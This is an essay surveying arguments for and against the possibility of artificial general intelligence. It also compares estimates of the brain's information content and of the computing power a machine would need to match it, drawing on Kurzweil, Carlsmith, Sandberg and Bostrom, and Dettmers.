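R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the size of the error. The designer cares about R(f), the expected error on new cases. Under suitable conditions R̂(f) is a good estimate of R(f), but only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. If the distribution has changed, R(f) can be high even when the training error is low.

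*Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) describes a system that distinguished huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy. Its developers then discovered that it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf pictures. It would presumably have misclassified a husky in the snow.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee depends on a stable distribution, but a machine might succeed without it. Doctors have no guarantee that next year's patients will resemble last year's, yet good doctors handle many cases they have never seen. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So at least one physical system, the brain, copes with a changing world using only its inherited structure and past experience. Their argument still needs a reason why brains can manage without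 the guarantee and machines can't.

They predict that machines will fail on tests made of constantly renewed material because, they say, machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, that reason is false, since almost every long question people type into a chatbot is a new sequence of words. They probably mean new kinds of situations, which makes the prediction more plausible but harder to check. They also argue that benchmarks exaggerate the abilities of present systems, though they acknowledge that bad benchmarks could not show that AGI is impossible.

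### The reply from physics

A common reply to such arguments is that neural networks are universal approximators. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy, so if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the existence of such a network does not mean that training will find it. They also doubt that there is any fixed function to find, because the right response keeps changing with the context. This is less convincing, since the context can be part of the input. A chatbot that receives the whole conversation each time can answer the same question differently at different points in the conversation while still computing the same function.

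A deeper reply comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what people now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle: a universal computer that operates by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer, which can. The argument for AGI then goes:

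1. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Like any isolated quantum system, it changes over a time t according to the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. So a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain to any accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith note that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Their more important reply is that nobody could ever set up the simulation. Doing so would require knowing the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They say their objection is that nobody can come to know a complex system's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known.

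This is a substantial concession, because if a computer could run the brain's equations, then a program that does what a brain does exists mathematically, and the difficulty is finding it. That makes AGI unattainable in practice, like a complete table of the best chess moves, but not impossible in principle. The two authors more or less accept this when they describe the models as unobtainable "in practice", although elsewhere they call AGI mathematically impossible.

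Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will measure the state of every particle in a brain. But this matters only if intelligence depends on the exact state. A cup of coffee disturbs an enormous number of molecules in the brain, and the person who drank it can still do arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith reply in effect that drugs and neurological diseases can ruin a person's thinking although they disturb only part of the system. This shows that some of the details matter, but not that all of them do. People can lose their hearing or the use of their legs without any loss of reasoning.

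They also object that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it could not predict an open environment. But a person is also only one history, and an AGI has to be able to hold a conversation without having to forecast what everybody else will say.

The same distinction answers a related worry in their book, that any approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from the original. A weather model is nearly useless for predicting whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months away, but the weather it produces for that afternoon is realistic. Similarly, the output of an approximate model of somebody's brain might soon differ from what that person would say but still make sense. Exponential deviation is therefore a serious problem for emulating a particular person but much less of one for building AGI.

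### Two senses of "cannot"

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a more general complaint about the book. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. He says the claim "complex systems cannot be modelled" could mean either that people don't currently know a mathematical method for modelling them (the "epistemic" reading) or that there could never be one (the "logical" reading). He thinks the book asserts the logical claim but supports only the epistemic one.

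A comparison with a real impossibility proof shows what he means. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist. The proof covers every program that anyone will ever write, including those in languages nobody has invented yet.

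Rapaport notes that the book cites Turing's result as an example of mathematical impossibility but gives no comparable proof. Its authors survey existing methods and conclude that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model". They expect mathematicians to find new types of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution that went further than the invention of calculus. They rely on physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg when they judge that this will not happen. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. This doesn't make a new revolution likely, but anyone who says that machines will never reach human-level intelligence has to rule one out. In their 2026 paper the two authors say only that they do not think the human mind can create such mathematics.

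The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate well-tested laws of thermodynamics, and nobody has identified a law that an AGI would violate.

Rapaport also raises a problem with the definition of a complex system. The book describes complex systems as those that people cannot model well enough to make the predictions that technology relies on. On that definition, it is trivially true that nobody can model a complex system this well, and the question becomes whether human cognition is one. The brain might be a complex system even if cognition, which is only some of what the brain does, is not. The textbook cited for this account gives it little support, because the textbook maintains that complex systems are algorithmic and that people can understand them.

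### Matching a brain without a model of it

The book's argument also depends on the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport rejects this because an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anybody. Human abilities vary a great deal, and an AGI's abilities only have to fall within the human range.

He thinks that demanding an accurate model amounts to demanding perfection. The book says, for instance, that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. The book also objects that a machine might miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people do both of these things too.

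Incomplete models may even be necessary. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model must ignore most of the world and that a thinker who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much a model can leave out before it stops working, and neither does Rapaport.

People build things they can't fully analyse. Rapaport points out that steam engines and computers are among the book's own examples of systems that can't be analysed mathematically. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics.

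Evolution is an even better counterexample. Natural selection produced the human brain without any mathematical model. Random variations arose, and those that helped organisms survive and reproduce became more common. A process can therefore produce intelligence that nobody understands.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution produced organisms, not computer programs, and that every program implements a mathematical model. But nobody has to write that model down in advance. When developers train a neural network, the training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the developers often can't say what the finished network computes. Landgrebe and Smith call such networks "implicit" models and deny that these can capture a complex system either. Since they have conceded that the brain's dynamics would be computable if known, they need to show that no feasible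 search could find a suitable program. Evolution's success doesn't prove that a feasible search could find one, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals.

### The cost of learning from examples

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an argument of exactly this kind. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They then claim to prove that finding one from data would take an infeasible amount of time.

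Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and no bias, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her computer can store programs up to some length K. She has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

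Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in some situation, a random guess is right 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia also needs only a small but non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

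van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is too hard, by relating it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. In other words, it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve quickly in every case.

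The rest of the proof is a reduction:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat the whole procedure enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

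A fast way to learn human-like behaviour would therefore also be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If there is no fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, Dr. Ingenia's method does not exist either.

Exponential growth in computing power would help little if the number of steps needed also grows exponentially. Suppose the search takes 2^n steps for a situation of n bits. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years for a situation of 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. If the speed of such machines doubles every two years, the situations they can handle in a given time get only one bit longer every two years.

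van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. They call existing systems "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests and are wrong in exponentially many situations. In a later typology of mistakes about AI, van Rooij and Guest include the point that AI systems cannot scale among the things that their fellow cognitive scientists should realise.

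### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the same proof would also rule out tasks that machines can already do. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to human behaviour. One could replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones.

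He traces the error to two different uses of the letter D. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in a reasonable time. The samples from Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour quickly need not work on them, and the reduction fails at its second step.

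If the authors meant a method that works for any distribution, Guerzhoy says, they have shown only that some functions, such as some ciphers, are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The online magazine Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, stated the theorem with a qualification, that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and anyone who builds a learning system makes such assumptions.

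Human behaviour has a lot of structure that such assumptions can exploit. A person playing chess, for example, almost always makes a legal move, which rules out most conceivable responses to a position. A problem can be hard in general even though a particular case is easy. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each clause contains only two terms.

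The claim that present systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard is also hard to believe. A program that picked the next word of a human sentence at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be right about once in 50,000 attempts, and language models do far better. This can't refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become longer and longer, but it suggests that human language is not one of the hard cases.

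Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. One is to give a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. The other is to find some part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and the outputs of some of these may look random to anybody who doesn't see the intermediate steps. But the problem may become easier if the training data include those steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, a machine's failure to learn isn't very interesting, because a person couldn't guess the key either.

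A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. No bias is best for every problem, but a suitable one can make a particular problem far easier. Networks with a bias towards patterns that can occur anywhere in a picture, for instance, learn to recognise objects more easily. Researchers may never find the right biases for AGI. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be infeasible to learn.

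Children seem to show that a system can learn to behave like the people around it within a few years, from a limited number of examples. They start with very good inductive biases, because evolution has already shaped their brains. A machine would need biases that work as well, and people might find these by experiment or, less directly, by studying brains.

### Bodies and upbringing

Children also have bodies and grow up among other people, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that nothing could become intelligent without these advantages. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and he expanded the critical report he wrote there into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). One of its central arguments concerned tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words.

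Riding a bicycle is the standard example. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar left, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better. Dreyfus concluded that programmers can't write such knowledge into a program, because the experts can't tell them what it is.

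This was a good objection to expert systems, programs made of rules that specialists had dictated. Fjelland thinks Dreyfus's conclusion is still correct, but admits that this argument looks much weaker against machines that learn. He discusses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned from 150,000 games between competent players and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Expert Go players can often say only that a position has "good shape", and AlphaGo acquired this kind of judgement without anyone having to explain it.

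But Fjelland thinks that AlphaGo's tacit knowledge belongs to an idealised, mathematical world, and that computers "are not in the world" in which people live. He says they will never acquire human-like intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act. He illustrates this with a story by Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats patients who have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of being watched by people who want to hurt them, and they all get worse. Then the reader learns that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. That fact explains the patients' distress better than any information about their brain chemistry could.

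The story shows how much context matters. But readers, very few of whom have been in a concentration camp, get the decisive context from a single sentence, which a machine could also receive. Fjelland would say that readers understand it only because they have lived among people and know what fear is. That may well be true of understanding in Searle's sense, but it is much less clear that a machine needs such a life to perform the task of inferring that the prisoners are afraid of their guards.

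Fjelland also argues that computers can't deal with causes because they can't intervene in the world. If A and B occur together, this alone doesn't show which causes the other. Somebody has to change A and see what happens to B. But he describes how researchers who suspected that smoking causes lung cancer had to rely on correlations, since they couldn't wait decades for an experiment. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have read it or heard it. And a computer can intervene if people connect it to something it can change. A program can alter a line of code, run it and compare the result with the earlier one, or it can control a robot arm.

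Some of his evidence is also out of date. He talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for the most human-like program five times. It called one of his questions dumb and then couldn't explain why. Mitsuku relied largely on hand-written rules, so its failure is weak evidence about programs that learn, and current language models can easily explain such things.

Even if the argument works, the phrase "as long as" limits Fjelland's conclusion to computers that lack bodies and upbringings. If computers can't be intelligent because they don't grow up in a society, then a robot that did grow up in one might be. Rapaport mentions Turing's 1950 suggestion that people could educate a machine as they educate a child. That might be slow and expensive, but nothing in Dreyfus's argument makes it impossible.

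A related but more modest view is that current AI lacks several things that larger models alone won't supply. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, including symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. He argues that no single advance in the design of AI systems can satisfy all 23, because progress on one kind of constraint is not by itself progress on the others. This doesn't quite follow, since a single process can satisfy many independent requirements at once, as evolution did when it produced animals that can see, digest food and fight off infections. But Bakshi also makes five predictions and specifies which test results would refute each one, so evidence could overturn his view fairly soon, unlike a claim about what will never happen.

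### What an impossibility proof would need

The mathematician Roger Penrose tried to show that AGI is impossible in principle by identifying something that brains do and no program could. He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that can't be proved from those axioms by those rules. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, and that their thinking therefore can't follow any such set of rules. Fjelland accepts this argument but doesn't rely on it.

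This argument at least has the right form, but most logicians reject it. A mathematician can't see that Gödel's statement is true unless she knows that the axioms are consistent. If some set of rules describes her thinking, she has no obvious way to know that those rules are consistent, since people make mistakes and contradict themselves. She can prove that if the axioms are consistent, then the statement is true, but a computer can prove that too.

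Turing proved that no computer can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This result has a similar limitation as evidence against AGI, because nobody has shown that people can do this either. Mathematicians have failed for decades to work out whether some short programs stop. If the same limit applies to people, it does not prevent machines from matching them.

Arguments about resources face a similar test. The human brain is a physical system that arose in a finite time and runs on about 20 watts, so anyone who argues that intelligence would require too much computation has to explain how brains manage it. Evolution might have given them an enormous head start, or neurons might do something with very few resources that chips can do only with far more. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they are claims about quantities and need support from estimates of how much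 evolution accomplished and how much computation a brain performs.

Critics have a stronger case when they argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues aimed their theorem partly at people who say AGI is inevitable if engineers continue on their present path. Guerzhoy rejects the theorem but agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

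## Calculations of how complex the brain is

Most estimates of the brain's complexity use one of two units. Some count the bits needed to describe the brain's design or wiring, and others count the operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. The same object can be simple by one measure and complex by the other. For example, a program of a few lines can print a trillion digits of pi, so the digits have a very short description, but computing them takes a huge amount of arithmetic.

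### The genome argument in bits

Kurzweil's claim that the brain has a simple design is a claim about bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each of them is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) estimates that the genome, much of which is repetitive, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He concludes that the brain's design is "about a billion times simpler" than the brain itself.

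A rough count of the wiring gives a smaller ratio. Anyone who wants to list the brain's connections has to name the neuron at the far end of each synapse. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10^9), or about 36 bits. For 10^14 synapses the list comes to

10^14 × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits ≈ 450 terabytes

This is between 4.5 million and 15 million times the size of Kurzweil's compressed genome, so his "billion" is about a hundred times too high. For the ratio to reach a billion, each synapse would need 300 to 1,000 bytes of description. In one of the many estimates collected in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), John Fiala uses only 16 bytes per synapse to identify the neurons at both ends and record the synapse's state. Kurzweil himself gave a much lower ratio in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he put the useful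 part of the genome at 23 million bytes and the wiring data at a million times that. The wiring would then fill 23 terabytes, or less than 2 bits per connection, which is far too little to identify the neuron each connection leads to.

The mistake barely affects his argument, because even the uncompressed genome is about 580,000 times smaller than the list of connections and so can't contain it.

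The amount of compression is more doubtful. In 2010 Kurzweil gave a figure of 50 million bytes after "lossless compression", in a passage that Skepticblog quotes. Science 2.0 objected that he was treating DNA sequences as unimportant because they appear in several places. That isn't quite fair, since lossless compression keeps every repeat by storing one copy and a note of where the others go. But the copies in a real genome have mutated separately, and no known program comes close to 50 megabytes without losing information. A better defence of Kurzweil's figure is that comparisons between species suggest natural selection preserves only about a tenth of the human genome. A tenth of 775 megabytes is 78 megabytes, which is within his range, and some of that is for building parts of the body other than the brain.

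### What the short description leaves out

On Freethought Blogs, Myers called the inference from a small genome to a simpler brain "bogus", mainly because cells have to interpret the genome as they develop. A comparison with the roundworm *C. elegans* makes this argument easier to assess. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Identifying one neuron among 302 takes 9 bits, so a list of every connection's target fits into about 8 kilobytes. The worm's genome of 100 million base pairs holds 25 megabytes, about 3,000 times more than this wiring list, whereas a human genome is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the wiring list for a human brain. The human genome is only about 31 times the size of the worm's, but it produces a brain with nearly 300 million times as many neurons. Genome size is therefore a poor measure of the resulting brain, and at best an upper limit on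 how much design the genome can carry.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". Whatever an animal can do without learning has to pass from parent to offspring through the genome, so evolution must have found compact wiring rules that produce useful behaviour, such as a newborn foal standing and walking within hours. Zador concludes that animals owe much more to inherited structure, and less to learning, than AI researchers tend to assume. His argument supports Kurzweil's belief that the rules are short, and it also means that they must be very good at producing useful behaviour.

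The genome also doesn't limit how much information experience adds, as Kurzweil accepts, and the amount could be enormous. Each optic nerve contains about a million fibres. If each fibre carried 10 bits per second, twenty years of 16-hour days would bring in about 4.2 × 10^15 bits through one eye, or about 530 terabytes, slightly more than the whole wiring list. Most of this input is repetitive and people forget nearly all of it, but an adult's brain could clearly still contain far more information than the genome.

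Kurzweil replies to both objections that development and learning are processes, and a computer can run a process. He says in Edge that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. This is a good reply if the question is only how many bits a description needs. A programmer who wanted to grow a brain from a genome would have to add the laws of chemistry, but the basic equations are short.

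A short description of the brain's design doesn't remove the complexity that Myers has in mind, because running the design would still take a great deal of computation. Henry Markram, who led a large European brain-simulation project, has estimated that simulating a human brain at the molecular level in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Simulating its growth from an egg would mean running something like that for years.

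AI developers don't have to simulate an embryo, because they don't use cells. The code that defines and trains a neural network may take a few thousand lines. The network starts with random connection strengths, and after training it may contain hundreds of billions of learned numbers. So a short design can produce a very large and capable system. But a short design may still be hard to find, because there are about 2^400,000,000 different 50-megabyte files and hardly any of them would produce a mind.

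### Enough operations, and the fewest

Estimates of the brain's speed go back at least to 1958, when John von Neumann multiplied 14 impressions per second by 10^10 nerve cells and got about 10^11 bits per second. Later figures range from 10^12 operations per second to 10^43 FLOP/s. These are often estimates of different things, which accounts for much of the spread.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one. A cleverer builder might need fewer. Similarly, a good estimate based on the brain gives an amount of computing power that would be enough for AGI, but AGI might need much less.

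Moravec made one of the best-known estimates by looking at a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers already understood. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million parts of an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14. Carlsmith calls this approach the *functional method*. It needs no theory of the neuron, but it assumes that simple programs capture everything useful the retina does and that the rest of the brain needs no more computation per gram.

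Both assumptions are open to doubt. Some recent neural networks that predict how individual retinal cells respond to natural images use 10^7 FLOP/s or more per cell. At that rate, the million cells whose fibres form an optic nerve would need 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 to scale from the retina to the brain gives 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the newer models as weak evidence, because it is unclear whether reproducing the cells' behaviour requires that much computation.

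Kurzweil also applied the functional method to several other brain regions. He based one estimate on a University of Texas simulation that reproduced the work of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum with 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. His estimates for the whole brain range from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and he adopted the highest to be cautious. He points out that this figure covers only the hardware.

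### Counting spikes

A more common approach is to count the signals that pass between neurons. Carlsmith calls it the *mechanistic method*, and its simplest form is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

In 1999 Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 10^14 synapses, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Carlsmith thinks such firing rates are much too high, because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second they would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

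He then has to decide how much arithmetic a spike is worth. On the simplest view, a spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent that with one addition. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP, which leaves room for the way the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds. The extremes are then:

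- Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He adds that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter and that his numbers come from back-of-the-envelope calculations.

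The range depends on Carlsmith's assumption that a synapse requires no computation when it isn't receiving a spike. At any moment, most synapses aren't. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second before doing any further arithmetic. He regards these constant updates as inefficient and unnecessary for performing the brain's tasks.

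A simulation must also compute whether each neuron fires, and the number of operations this takes depends heavily on the model. A unit from an artificial neural network needs about one operation per update, or 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons at a hundred updates per second. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, needs 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, needs 1,200 operations per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess is that Hodgkin-Huxley is already more detailed than necessary.

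### How the level of detail sets the answer

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom made a separate estimate for each level of detail at which a brain might be emulated. A model of the average activity in groups of neurons would need about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a network of individual spiking neurons 10^18. A model that included each cell's metabolism would need 10^25, one that tracked the states of protein complexes 10^27, and one that followed the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43.

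These figures are very rough. Carlsmith notes that the one for spiking neurons doesn't match the method behind it, which multiplies 10^15 components by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second to get 10^19. But a tenfold error matters little in a list that spans 28 powers of ten. The estimate depends almost entirely on the level of detail chosen, and the right level can't be determined by arithmetic. Participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation seemed to agree that it lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, whose computing requirements differ by a factor of ten million. These participants had chosen to attend a workshop on emulation, so their views may not be representative.

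Carlsmith proposes a test for which details matter. A process inside a cell can affect what a person says or does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out everything else. This principle is sensible and makes the molecular estimates look irrelevant to AGI. But it is hard to apply, because nobody can yet record all the inputs to a neuron at once, and for most circuits nobody knows what task the signals serve.

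### Limits from energy and wiring

Two other methods avoid the details of neurons almost completely. One starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. On its 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most

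20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg published a bound of about 2 × 10^22 bit erasures per second in 2016, using a somewhat smaller energy per bit. Ordinary computers erase many bits for every FLOP, so the corresponding number of FLOP/s should if anything be lower. A computation that erases nothing could in theory escape the bound, but Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy. If that holds for the whole brain, the brain erases roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, which is close to the range Carlsmith reached by counting spikes.

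AI Impacts instead based its estimate on communication within the brain. It estimated that signals travel along the brain's connections 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 times per second, and compared this with a standard measure of how fast computers follow links in a network. The computers it looked at followed about 1.7 links for every thousand FLOP. If brains have the same ratio, they perform the equivalent of about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio in brains, which seem to devote far more of their material to connections than chips do.

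### What a single neuron can do

All the estimates based on spikes would be too low if each neuron were itself a powerful computer. The best-known evidence that neurons are this powerful comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They built a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron from the cortex, fed it random inputs at its synapses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its behavior millisecond by millisecond. A network needed seven layers, with 128 channels in each, to do this accurately. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* describes the finding as showing that one neuron has the computational complexity of a network of five to eight layers.

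Carlsmith calculated that the network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, which is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is more likely than not to be enough.

Beniaguev and colleagues also traced the difficulty to one type of receptor, known as NMDA. When they removed the currents through these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the simulated neuron. NMDA receptors stay open for a relatively long time and respond to the local voltage, so inputs that arrive close together can reinforce one another. These receptors are common in real brains and important for learning, which is a reason not to dismiss the result as a quirk of the simulation.

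But the computation needed to predict something can exceed the useful computation it performs. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, though the hurricane does no useful computation. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might do as well. They were also predicting another simulation, on random inputs, with more precision than the brain may need. As a direct test, they suggest teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If it could learn to do so, the case for very large estimates would be much stronger.

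Other results point towards simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation in a detailed simulated neuron's responses, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions is an even better example of a complicated mechanism with a simple function. The electrical processes in its branches and cell body appear to multiply two quantities by adding their logarithms, while a computer can multiply them in one operation.

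Crabs and their relatives have a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the rhythm of the stomach. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of this circuit, and found that very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, says that its biological details help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. So the details a simple model omits may matter in situations that the modellers didn't test.

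### Dettmers's estimate

The most pessimistic widely cited estimate of the computing power needed for AGI comes from a blog post by the deep-learning researcher Dettmers (2015). He argued that a neuron resembles a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same small filter at many positions in an image. His main evidence was the dendritic spike, a local electrical pulse in a dendrite, one of the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. He reasoned that if these pulses process information before it reaches the cell body, counting only the spikes that a neuron sends out misses most of the processing.

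His formula, as Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, reconstructs it, is

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The first two numbers count the neurons in the brain and the updates per second. The first bracket contains 10,000 synapses per neuron and five steps of recent history. The second contains five branches on each of 50 dendrites and another five steps of history. Dettmers regards the total as a lower bound because it leaves out learning, chemical signalling by proteins, changes in gene activity and much else.

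Byrnes objects mainly to the multiplication. The formula pairs every synapse with every branch of the neuron, though each synapse sits on only one of them. A program could add up the inputs to each branch and then combine the branches, so the work should grow with the number of synapses *plus* the number of branches:

- Multiplied: 10,000 × 250 = 2,500,000
- Added: 10,000 + 250 = 10,250

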